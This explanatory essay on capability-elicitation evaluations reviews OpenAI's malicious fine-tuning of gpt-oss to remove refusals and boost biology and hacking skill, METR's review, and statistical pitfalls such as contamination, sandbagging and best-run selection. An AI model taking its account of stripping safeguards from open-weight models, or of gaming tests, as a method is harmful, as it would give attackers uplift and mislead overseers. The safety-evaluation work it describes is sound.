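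On the long written questions, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so part of the improvement there came from answering at all. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's overall improvement to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing. The specialist questions, including those that took the most expertise to write, therefore account for only a small share.

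OpenAI also tried using more computing power on each question in the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It had several copies of the model answer independently and took the most common answer, but the score stayed about the same.

OpenAI also looked for ability that an attacker might restore by pretraining gpt-oss further. It had filtered some hazardous text out of the model's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini. When OpenAI trained o4-mini to stop refusing in the same way, the two models did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not gain much quickly by pretraining gpt-oss on more biology. This is reasonable for the halved datasets, since half of a large collection probably covers most of its main ideas. The comparison is weaker evidence about the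 hazardous text that OpenAI filtered out, and Wallace and colleagues list adding it back as one way an attacker might do better than they did.

SecureBio ran four further tests, including a version of its virology test that was text-only because gpt-oss can't read images. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with web access. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. Overall, it found that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave less thorough answers.

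On most of the biology tests, at least one open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned those models, so their worst-case scores would be higher. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss appear to add more than it does, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that it adds little.

### Hacking competitions as training data

For hacking, OpenAI trained a separate copy of gpt-oss with RL on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. These came from high-school and college competitions, plus some whose level wasn't stated. OpenAI kept the professional challenges for the final test. It decided when to stop training using a public set called Cybench, after removing challenges that overlapped with its other sets.

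The model could browse the web, so it could have looked up a published solution, and RL would have rewarded it for doing so. To prevent this, OpenAI had o3 search several times for every website with a solution or the source code of a challenge, and blocked all of those sites. It also blocked any page that contained the flag and most pages that contained the challenge's name. Wallace and colleagues saw no cheating through the browser.

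The model improved on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error and finished 3 points below o3. OpenAI also tested it on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps. No model completed any of these exercises without hints.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped most in biology, but gpt-oss had never refused on the hacking tests, and web pages rarely helped. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools, and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, so the researchers didn't expect a few hundred more challenges to change much.

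CTF-Dojo's records helped Qwen3-32B much more, perhaps because that model had less prior training of this kind. But OpenAI's data may also have been too limited. A model can learn only some of the skills needed for professional competition challenges from student ones, and OpenAI didn't report whether scores were still rising as it added challenges.

OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning. An internal model, a precursor of o3, attempted the high-school and uncategorised challenges, and the researchers trained gpt-oss on its successful attempts. This brought no improvement. To reduce the mismatch between these demonstrations and gpt-oss's own outputs, they had gpt-oss rewrite every message in its own words and trained it on the new version, which didn't help either.

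Rewording may have fixed only part of the mismatch. It changes the explanation of each command but not the order or choice of commands, and gpt-oss might never have chosen the precursor's sequence. Another possible reason is that gpt-oss already did well on high-school challenges, so it could learn little from successful solutions to them. Wallace and colleagues describe their work on SFT as brief and tested neither explanation. Their result covers only one set of demonstrations, and an attacker with good solutions to harder problems might get further.

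Other methods did little better, and none added more than four points. One was to have the model propose several next steps and pick the best. The researchers also estimated what an attacker could achieve by trying again and again, using the pass@k formula with an added exponent, α:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is again the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for the model repeating its mistakes. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. They estimated from their data that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on somebody else's live network would probably attract attention.

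Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was weak in both subjects. They say frontier capabilities need examples that specialists have carefully chosen, and that theirs were still fairly few and didn't cover all the skills. The hacking data was strong on cryptography puzzles but had no examples of zero-days, which are flaws in real software that its makers don't yet know about. The researchers also used simple tools, and more elaborate software around the model might have raised its scores.

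### What METR asked OpenAI to change

OpenAI showed its method to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang for outside review. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had already tried malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. That left little time to recruit biologists and have them write, check and correct a new training set.

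METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent, including one to train on biology data more like ProtocolQA. METR focused on this test because it was the only one of four biology evaluations where o3 had not already passed the expert baseline. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss passed that baseline too, OpenAI might have to rate the model High. According to METR, OpenAI responded by adding the protocols with errors from o3.

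The reviewers also urgently asked OpenAI to check ProtocolQA itself, since an earlier version had made models look better than they were. OpenAI fixed it and ran all the models again. On the reviewers' advice, it added a new protocol test using the experts' unpublished protocols, which models couldn't have seen before. The new training data came from a model.

OpenAI and METR seem to count the adopted recommendations differently. METR reports that OpenAI's model card lists nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference may be an urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI also says in the card that it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones.

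OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers therefore can't tell what ProtocolQA score would have changed the decision to release gpt-oss. One reviewer had suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap in what the tests covered.

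Under METR's nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve the review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Did the new data teach debugging or the test?

The training data that OpenAI added closely resembles ProtocolQA, since both put errors into existing protocols for the model to find.

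A model could improve on such questions by learning to work out what each step depends on, a skill it could also use on protocols no one had tampered with. Or it could learn what planted errors usually look like, which would raise its ProtocolQA score but be of little use in a laboratory. The training set and the test might also have shared some protocols. OpenAI blocked websites that might contain the original protocols during the test, but Wallace and colleagues don't report removing those protocols from the training data.

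These risks matter less here than in most tests because OpenAI wanted an upper bound. If the extra data inflated the ProtocolQA score and the model still fell short of the experts, its real ability is probably even lower. METR's advice was therefore sound, even though following it carried some risk of training to the test. If the model had scored above 54%, OpenAI would have had much more trouble interpreting the result.

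But this reasoning assumes that the synthetic errors were good enough to train on. No program can check whether an error spoils a laboratory protocol, and Wallace and colleagues don't describe any expert review of o3's errors. If many of the errors didn't spoil the protocols, gpt-oss may have done badly because its training data was poor, and an attacker with better data could get better results from the model.

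OpenAI could have distinguished between these possibilities by training one copy of gpt-oss with the synthetic protocols and another without them, then comparing their scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. If the protocols raised both scores, they probably taught some real debugging, but if they raised only the ProtocolQA score, the model had mostly learned the format. Wallace and colleagues report results only for the full mixture. The fine-tuned model also stayed below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, so the conclusion about debugging doesn't depend on ProtocolQA alone.

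GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, also scores below the experts on ProtocolQA, so scoring below them is less reassuring about a model's overall danger than it seemed in 2025.

### Later tests of open-weight models

Other developers now have a published method to follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats analysis of malicious fine-tuning as necessary for assessing an open-weight model's worst case, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

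The closest successor to OpenAI's test comes from Thinking Machines, an American AI company that released the weights of its 975-billion-parameter Inkling model in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits OpenAI with the framework. It describes fine-tuning Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

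This was a narrower test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the fine-tuned models as a way to estimate what Inkling can do without its safeguards, and neither account mentions any training on biology or hacking problems. The omission may not have changed the result much, since removing refusals was one of the two main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology test. But the test doesn't show how much an attacker could add with good data. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific findings that a model learns from particular documents. Removing refusals won't teach a model the contents of documents it never read, but an attacker could train it on them.

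Both companies considered how their model compared with existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each pass such a comparison and still together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level, because each release raises the baseline for the next. That baseline now includes gpt-oss. They therefore recommend that developers also judge each model's risk in absolute terms. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, want the capability levels that trigger concern to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

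## How does the data source bias the capability estimate?

Wallace and colleagues reported results only for their full mixture of data, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much gpt-oss's scores depended on that mixture. An experiment on a much smaller model suggests the choice of data can matter a lot. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model separately on four public datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, differed by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset. If a developer had set a threshold within that range, the choice of dataset would have determined whether the model crossed it.

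### Bias depends on the question

An estimate is biased if it tends to come out too high or too low however often the evaluator repeats the test:

bias = E[S] − θ

S is the model's score after training on the chosen data, E[S] is the average of that score over many training runs and test sets, and θ is the true value the evaluator wants to know.

If the question is what the model can do now, θ is the best score it could reach with its existing knowledge and skills. If the question is what a given adversary could get the model to do, θ is the best score that adversary could get from it with the data, money and expertise available to them.

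Suppose a model could score 45% on a test with what it already knows, and a criminal group with a strong teacher model and a few specialists could raise that to 65%. An evaluator who has the teacher but no specialists gets 55%. That score overstates what the model can do now by 10 points, because the teacher supplied some of the ability, and understates what the group could achieve by 10 points. A longer or better test wouldn't remove both errors, because a single score can't equal both 45% and 65%.

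Except in experiments with password-locked models, nobody knows the model's true capability, so an evaluator has to work out the likely direction of the estimate's error from how the training data was made.

| Data source | Error about what the model can do now | Error about what an adversary could make of it | Main cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Too low if the model could outdo the experts, too high if they teach it new facts | Too low if the adversary can use RL, too high if they couldn't hire such experts | The model learns human methods, along with their limits | Run RL on the same tasks |
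| Synthetic data | Too high if the test has the same quirks, too low if many examples are wrong | The same, unless the adversary has better data | Planted problems differ from natural ones | Test on natural problems and have experts review a sample |
| Weaker teacher | Too low | Too low | The model learns the teacher's mistakes | Add a few expert demonstrations and see whether the score jumps |
| Stronger teacher | Too high | About right at first, then too low as better teachers appear | The teacher supplies knowledge and methods | Train another copy on its own correct answers |
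| Proxy tasks | Too low if the skill doesn't transfer | Too low if the adversary has hazardous data | The training leaves out the dangerous subject | Compare with a small hazardous set |
| Hazardous data | Too high if the model learns new facts from it | Too high if the adversary couldn't get such data | The data teaches the subject as well as bringing it out | Compare with harmless data on the same skill |

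A result is most convincing when the training data would be expected to bias the score in the other direction. A high score after training on a weaker teacher's answers is strong evidence of ability, because that training tends to hold a model back. A low score after training on good hazardous data is fairly reassuring, since the data should have raised it. A low score after training on a weaker teacher's answers, or a high score after training on good hazardous data, is much harder to interpret.

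Wang and Heckel propose a way to avoid choosing a dataset. Their method first teaches the model the format using RL on a single example with a known answer. The model then trains on the test questions without the answer key, and the most common of its 32 answers to each question counts as correct. Changing the single example moved the MATH500 score by less than one point. On a set of hospital cases with no training data, the method raised one medical model's score from 69.4% to 86%.

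To check whether training on the test questions inflates scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same. But a majority vote can't grade a computer program or a long experimental plan, and it rewards a model for agreeing with itself even when it is wrong. When Wang and Heckel left out the single example, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers. The method also adds almost no outside knowledge, so it can help estimate what a model can do now but is of little use for estimating what an adversary with good data could achieve.

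### Memorised answers and close copies

Contamination makes an estimate too high whichever question the evaluator is asking, because memorising the answer to an old problem doesn't help anyone solve a new one. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that evaluators can't detect it from the usual training measurements, because the model's predictions of the training data and its test accuracy both improve, as they would if it were learning something useful. Evaluators need outside evidence, such as reworded test questions that were kept back or new questions written after the training data was complete.

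Developers also search their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million possible pairs, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. An evaluator with 300 expert demonstrations and 100 test items has only 30,000 pairs, few enough for a model to read every one.

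How much overlap is acceptable depends on how the score will be used. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), the developers of the Tulu 3 language models excluded a training dataset if it overlapped with more than 2% of their test suite. On a 100-item test, 2% is two questions, which would hardly affect a comparison between scores of 40% and 80% but could push a model across a threshold.

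Searches of this kind can miss most close copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that teach a model how to solve a test item but are worded differently. A protocol for measuring the acidity of vinegar, with the reading and calibration steps swapped, would be a semantic duplicate of the pond-water protocol. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a coding test, in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. They tested filters that several developers use, and no single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates.

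Keeping training and test items separate doesn't prevent fine-tuning on a benchmark from inflating the capability estimate. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it improved as much on the half it hadn't trained on. Its score on a different test, which involves reasoning about mysteries, stayed near 28%. Training on text that was only similar in topic to MuSR had little effect. An evaluator who split MuSR in the usual way would have measured a gain of 20 points or more on the held-out items, with no sign that the gain was limited to MuSR.

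The evidence that the gain was so narrow has weaknesses, though. Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the mystery test, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the reasoning in the training answers, so some of the gain on MuSR may have come from distillation. In coding, training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on a different test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, so this training taught something more general.

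Evaluators need training data that resembles the test closely enough to teach the format, and even more closely to expose sandbagging. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a control test, a second test from the same field on which the model already scores well above chance. If training raises both scores, the model has probably improved at the skill, but if only the score on the original test rises, the evaluator should suspect that the model has learned that test.

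METR's elicitation guidelines call for specific evidence of memorisation before an evaluator discards a task with a surprisingly high score. Such evidence includes a model quoting long passages from a known solution, writing a finished program straight out when the task normally takes repeated debugging, or scoring highly while its reasoning shows that it misunderstood the task. The evaluator then removes the task and reweights the rest, and may need to write replacements if several tasks are affected. Without a rule like this, a developer who wants to release a model could lower its score by declaring its best results memorised.

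### Skills that the data leaves out

Gaps in the training data can be hard to see in a total score. In one of the simple models in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, training that improves performance by Δ on a fraction π of the cases and does nothing for the rest improves overall performance by π · Δ. Demonstrations that raise a model's score by 40 points on a tenth of the test raise its total by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error of a 100-item test. If that tenth covers the step at which amateurs usually fail, the total hides the most important result. Evaluators should therefore report a score for each skill.

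Covering every skill by chance takes more examples than one might expect. If a task involves n skills and each demonstration shows one of them at random, the average number needed to see them all is

n · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For 20 skills this comes to about 72 demonstrations, so an evaluator who stops at 50 may miss a late rise in the score when the last missing skills are covered. Assigning the skills to experts in advance reduces the number needed to 20.

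A gap in the training data lowers the score only if the test covers the missing skill. If the same experts wrote the training data and the test, they may have left the same skills out of both. Suppose none of them has ever worked with tissue samples, so neither the demonstrations nor the test mentions them. The model may then do very well on the test, but nobody would know how it handles tissue. More demonstrations from the same experts wouldn't help, but a test written by people from another laboratory might.

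### Comparing models that trained differently

Developers often want to know whether a new model is more capable than existing ones, but unequal training can distort the comparison. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among models pretrained with the same amount of computing power, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

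Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage disappeared, apparently because they had already trained on more material that resembled the tests. The researchers don't consider this cheating, but it means that the original scores partly reflected that earlier training.

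A safety test can overstate how much more an attacker would gain from a new model than from existing ones. This happens when a developer fine-tunes only its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can also happen when the developer fine-tunes none of the models, because an older model with too little training on the task can look less dangerous than it is.

Equal training also makes results on different tests more consistent. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 tests, before and after giving each model the same fine-tuning for each test. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two tests rank every pair of models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two tests agreed on about 88% of pairs on average, up from 76%. *Leaderboard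 Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, tuning every model before testing ranks models by underlying quality even when developers train strategically for the test.

Fine-tuning models on the same data before comparing them will be harder for evaluators of hazardous abilities. Zhang and colleagues used only tests with at least 1,000 training examples, and left out six on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that it can take a lot of training to make the comparison fair, and that the data may be too expensive or may not exist. The same data may also suit one model better than another. A model will probably imitate demonstrations more easily if another model from its family wrote them. An evaluator can reduce this advantage by using demonstrations from several models and choosing the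 training settings separately for each model being tested.

### Choosing the best run and fixing easy failures

An evaluator who trains many copies of a model and reports the highest test score will tend to report one that luck has raised. Suppose an evaluator trains four copies, each on a different data source, and all four have a true score of 50%. If each copy answers a different set of 100 questions, the scores will typically vary by about 5 points around 50%, and the best of the four will average about 55%. The inflation is smaller if all the copies answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores.

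METR's guidelines address this with two sets of tasks, a development set and a test set. The evaluator uses the development set to improve the model, and can try any number of datasets, prompts and tools while doing so. They look for the most important causes of failure, try to fix them and repeat. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or once they have fixed the five most important types and new ones keep appearing. They run the best version on the test set only after they have stopped.

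Even at that stage, METR wants evaluators to correct spurious failures. A failure is spurious if the model keeps making the same kind of mistake and an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct it. For example, an agent may repeatedly stop to wait for approval that no one will give. The evaluator can fix the fault and rerun the task, correct the attempt and let it continue, or count the attempt as a success. Failures caused by poor reasoning or a lack of knowledge still count in the score if the evaluator has already tried to fix them on the development set.

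Some failures fall between these categories. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of time. Telling it to hurry would help on this task but might cause mistakes on others. METR lets the evaluator either correct such failures during the test or try to fix them on the development set and accept any that remain.

These corrections can change a score as much as a new dataset would. Suppose a model solves 52 of 100 test items, and 10 of its 48 failures are spurious. Counting those 10 as successes raises the score to 62%. If the evaluator instead fixes the fault and reruns those 10 items, the model may solve about half of them and score 57%. Counting them as successes is reasonable for a cautious upper estimate, but rerunning them gives a better idea of what the model can do. METR asks for a written reason for every item still counted as a failure, so an outside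 reviewer can check the evaluator's judgement against the transcripts. If the model scores much higher on the development set than on the test set, METR also treats this as a sign that the training has fitted the practice tasks too closely.

The evaluator makes many choices that could raise or lower the result. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering an evaluation before running it. For elicitation fine-tuning, the registered plan could state which data sources the evaluator will use, how many copies of the model they will train on each, and how they will choose between them.

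### An example with a threshold of 50%

Suppose a developer has decided that a score of 50% on a test of 100 laboratory questions would be a reason for concern. It trains four copies of one model, each on data from a different source, and gives them all the same test. If p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 52%, the square root is about 0.05, so the interval runs from about 42% to 62%.

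| Training data | Score | 95% interval | Interval adjusted for four results |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier model's answers | 35% | 26–44% | 23–47% |
| Harmless protocols | 44% | 34–54% | 32–56% |
| Expert demonstrations | 52% | 42–62% | 40–64% |
| A stronger model's answers | 61% | 51–71% | 49–73% |

The last column uses 2.5 instead of 1.96 because any of the developer's four intervals could miss its true value by chance. The larger multiplier keeps the chance that at least one of them misses at about 5%.

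The average of the four scores is 48%, just below the threshold, but it can't be used to answer either question about the model. If the developer added another bad dataset, the average would fall even though the model would be just as dangerous.

The copy trained on the earlier model's answers scores clearly below 50%, even with the wider interval. This is the most statistically certain result in the table but one of the least useful, because training on a weaker model's answers tends to limit how well the copy performs. The interval accounts only for the choice of test questions, not for bias from the data or differences between training runs. In an earlier experiment, one small Mistral model's scores varied by about 17 points between runs.

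The developer can't tell whether the copy trained on harmless protocols and the one trained on expert demonstrations are above or below the threshold. If the one trained on expert demonstrations kept scoring 52%, the developer would need about 2,400 questions to show that its true score was above 50%, and SecureBio's virology test has only 322.

The copy trained on the stronger model's answers is above 50% on the ordinary interval but not on the adjusted one. The conclusion becomes weaker still if the questions come in groups. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) gives a warning of this kind about its own results, where 40 rated outputs came from only eight task templates and the intervals treated them as independent. If the developer's 100 questions consist of four about each of 25 protocols, a copy that misunderstands a protocol may get all four wrong. With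 m questions in each group and a correlation of r between answers in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · r

If r is 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the interval for the best copy widens from 51–71% to 48–74%.

The developer can be confident that the data source matters, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 26 points, with an interval of roughly 12 to 40. The 9-point gap between the stronger model's answers and the expert demonstrations is less certain. If the developer treats the two scores as separate samples, the interval runs from −5 to 23 points. But both copies answered the same questions, so the developer can compare them question by question. If the copy trained on the stronger model's answers solves 13 questions that the expert-trained copy misses, and misses 4 that the expert-trained copy solves, the interval narrows to about 1 to 17 points.

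So the developer can't say whether the model can reach 50% with what it already knows. An adversary who can train it on a stronger model's answers could probably get it past the threshold, although the evidence isn't conclusive. If the developer had reported only one of the four scores, without an interval, readers couldn't have seen this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found such intervals noticeably absent from ordinary question-and-answer tests.

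### How to find the errors

The developer in this example could learn more by training a fifth copy on all four datasets. If it scored 68%, the model would probably be learning different things from each source, and an adversary who combined them could do better than any of the separate results suggest. If it scored 50%, the earlier model's weak answers might be lowering the score, which the developer could check by leaving them out. The datasets probably differ in size, so the developer should also compare equal numbers of examples from each, as Wang and Heckel did. Otherwise a source could look better just because it was larger.

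Plotting the score against the amount of data helps show whether training has reached its limit, but the curve can flatten more than once. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* explains that a model often learns the answer format quickly and the underlying skill more slowly. A model might rise from 20% to 38% after ten demonstrations, reach only 40% after a hundred, and then climb to 52% after three hundred. An evaluator who stopped at a hundred would mistake the end of format learning for the model's limit. Giving the model a few worked examples in the prompt before fine-tuning shows roughly how much of the early gain comes from learning the format.

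When a stronger teacher or hazardous data raises the score, an evaluator can repeat the training while updating only a tiny part of the model. Training only a few dozen parameters, as in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, leaves very little room to store new facts. If a similar restriction preserves most of the gain, the data probably brought out an ability the model already had. Losing most of the gain is less informative, because such a small change may not be enough to bring the ability out.

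Evaluators should hold out whole skills as well as individual items. For example, they could train a model on calibration and timing errors, then test it on spoiled samples as well as new errors of the kinds it trained on. A gain on the spoiled samples would be better evidence of general troubleshooting than a gain on new calibration errors. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* shows how to report the weaker kind of test honestly. Of the 281 valid claims in one of its test sets, 276 came from the same task families as the training data. The paper states that nobody documented a check for items shared between the two sets, and it claims separation only for the other five.

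METR also recommends testing the whole procedure on a reference model to see whether the score matches what evaluators already know about that model. A password-locked model is especially useful for this. If it scores 60% with the password and 45% after training on expert demonstrations, the fine-tuned score understates its ability by about 15 points. The error could be larger for an ordinary model.

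Readers need to know which data sources failed as well as which one worked. If a developer publishes only the 61%, readers can't tell whether it was the only result or the best of twenty. AISI's protocol starts from a baseline and a pilot study, and its researchers share negative results as well as positive ones. A useful report would give the composition of each dataset, the score and interval for each run, and the rule for choosing between runs.

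### Why not simply take the highest score?

Someone running a worst-case test might object that most of this is unnecessary. An attacker will use whatever data works best, so the evaluator should do the same and report 61%. Missing a real danger may also do far more harm than delaying a safe release. This is a good reason to give more weight to high scores than to low ones, and in particular to reject the 48% average.

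But a high score shows what an attacker could achieve only if the attacker could reproduce the result. If the best copy had memorised test answers, it would be no better at solving an attacker's new problem. The attacker would also need similar training data. If the copy was simply lucky, its score would probably fall on new questions. To account for luck, the evaluator can choose the best source on the development set and then test the copy trained on it on fresh questions.

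The highest score can also underestimate the capability. All four sources might lack the same skill, and an attacker might have better data or combine fine-tuning with other methods. Casper and colleagues list several ways to alter an open-weight model that fine-tuning tests don't cover, such as merging it with another model. They write that nobody yet understands in general which attacks an evaluator needs to try. The highest score from a few attempts is therefore closer to a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do, provided the score is genuine.

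Taking the maximum also gives developers a reason to put in less effort. A developer that trains on one dataset will usually report a lower maximum than one that trains on ten, so the more careful developer appears to have the more dangerous model. The rule works only if the evaluator sets the minimum effort in advance, including which sources to try and how much data to use from each.

In the example, the developer should treat 61% as a warning and test that copy again on new questions before releasing the model. If the copy scored 58% on 200 new questions, the interval would be about 51–65%, and the developer would have good reason to think an attacker with a similar teacher could get the model past the threshold. If it scored 45%, the developer should check for memorised answers and differences in difficulty between the two tests before concluding the first result was luck.
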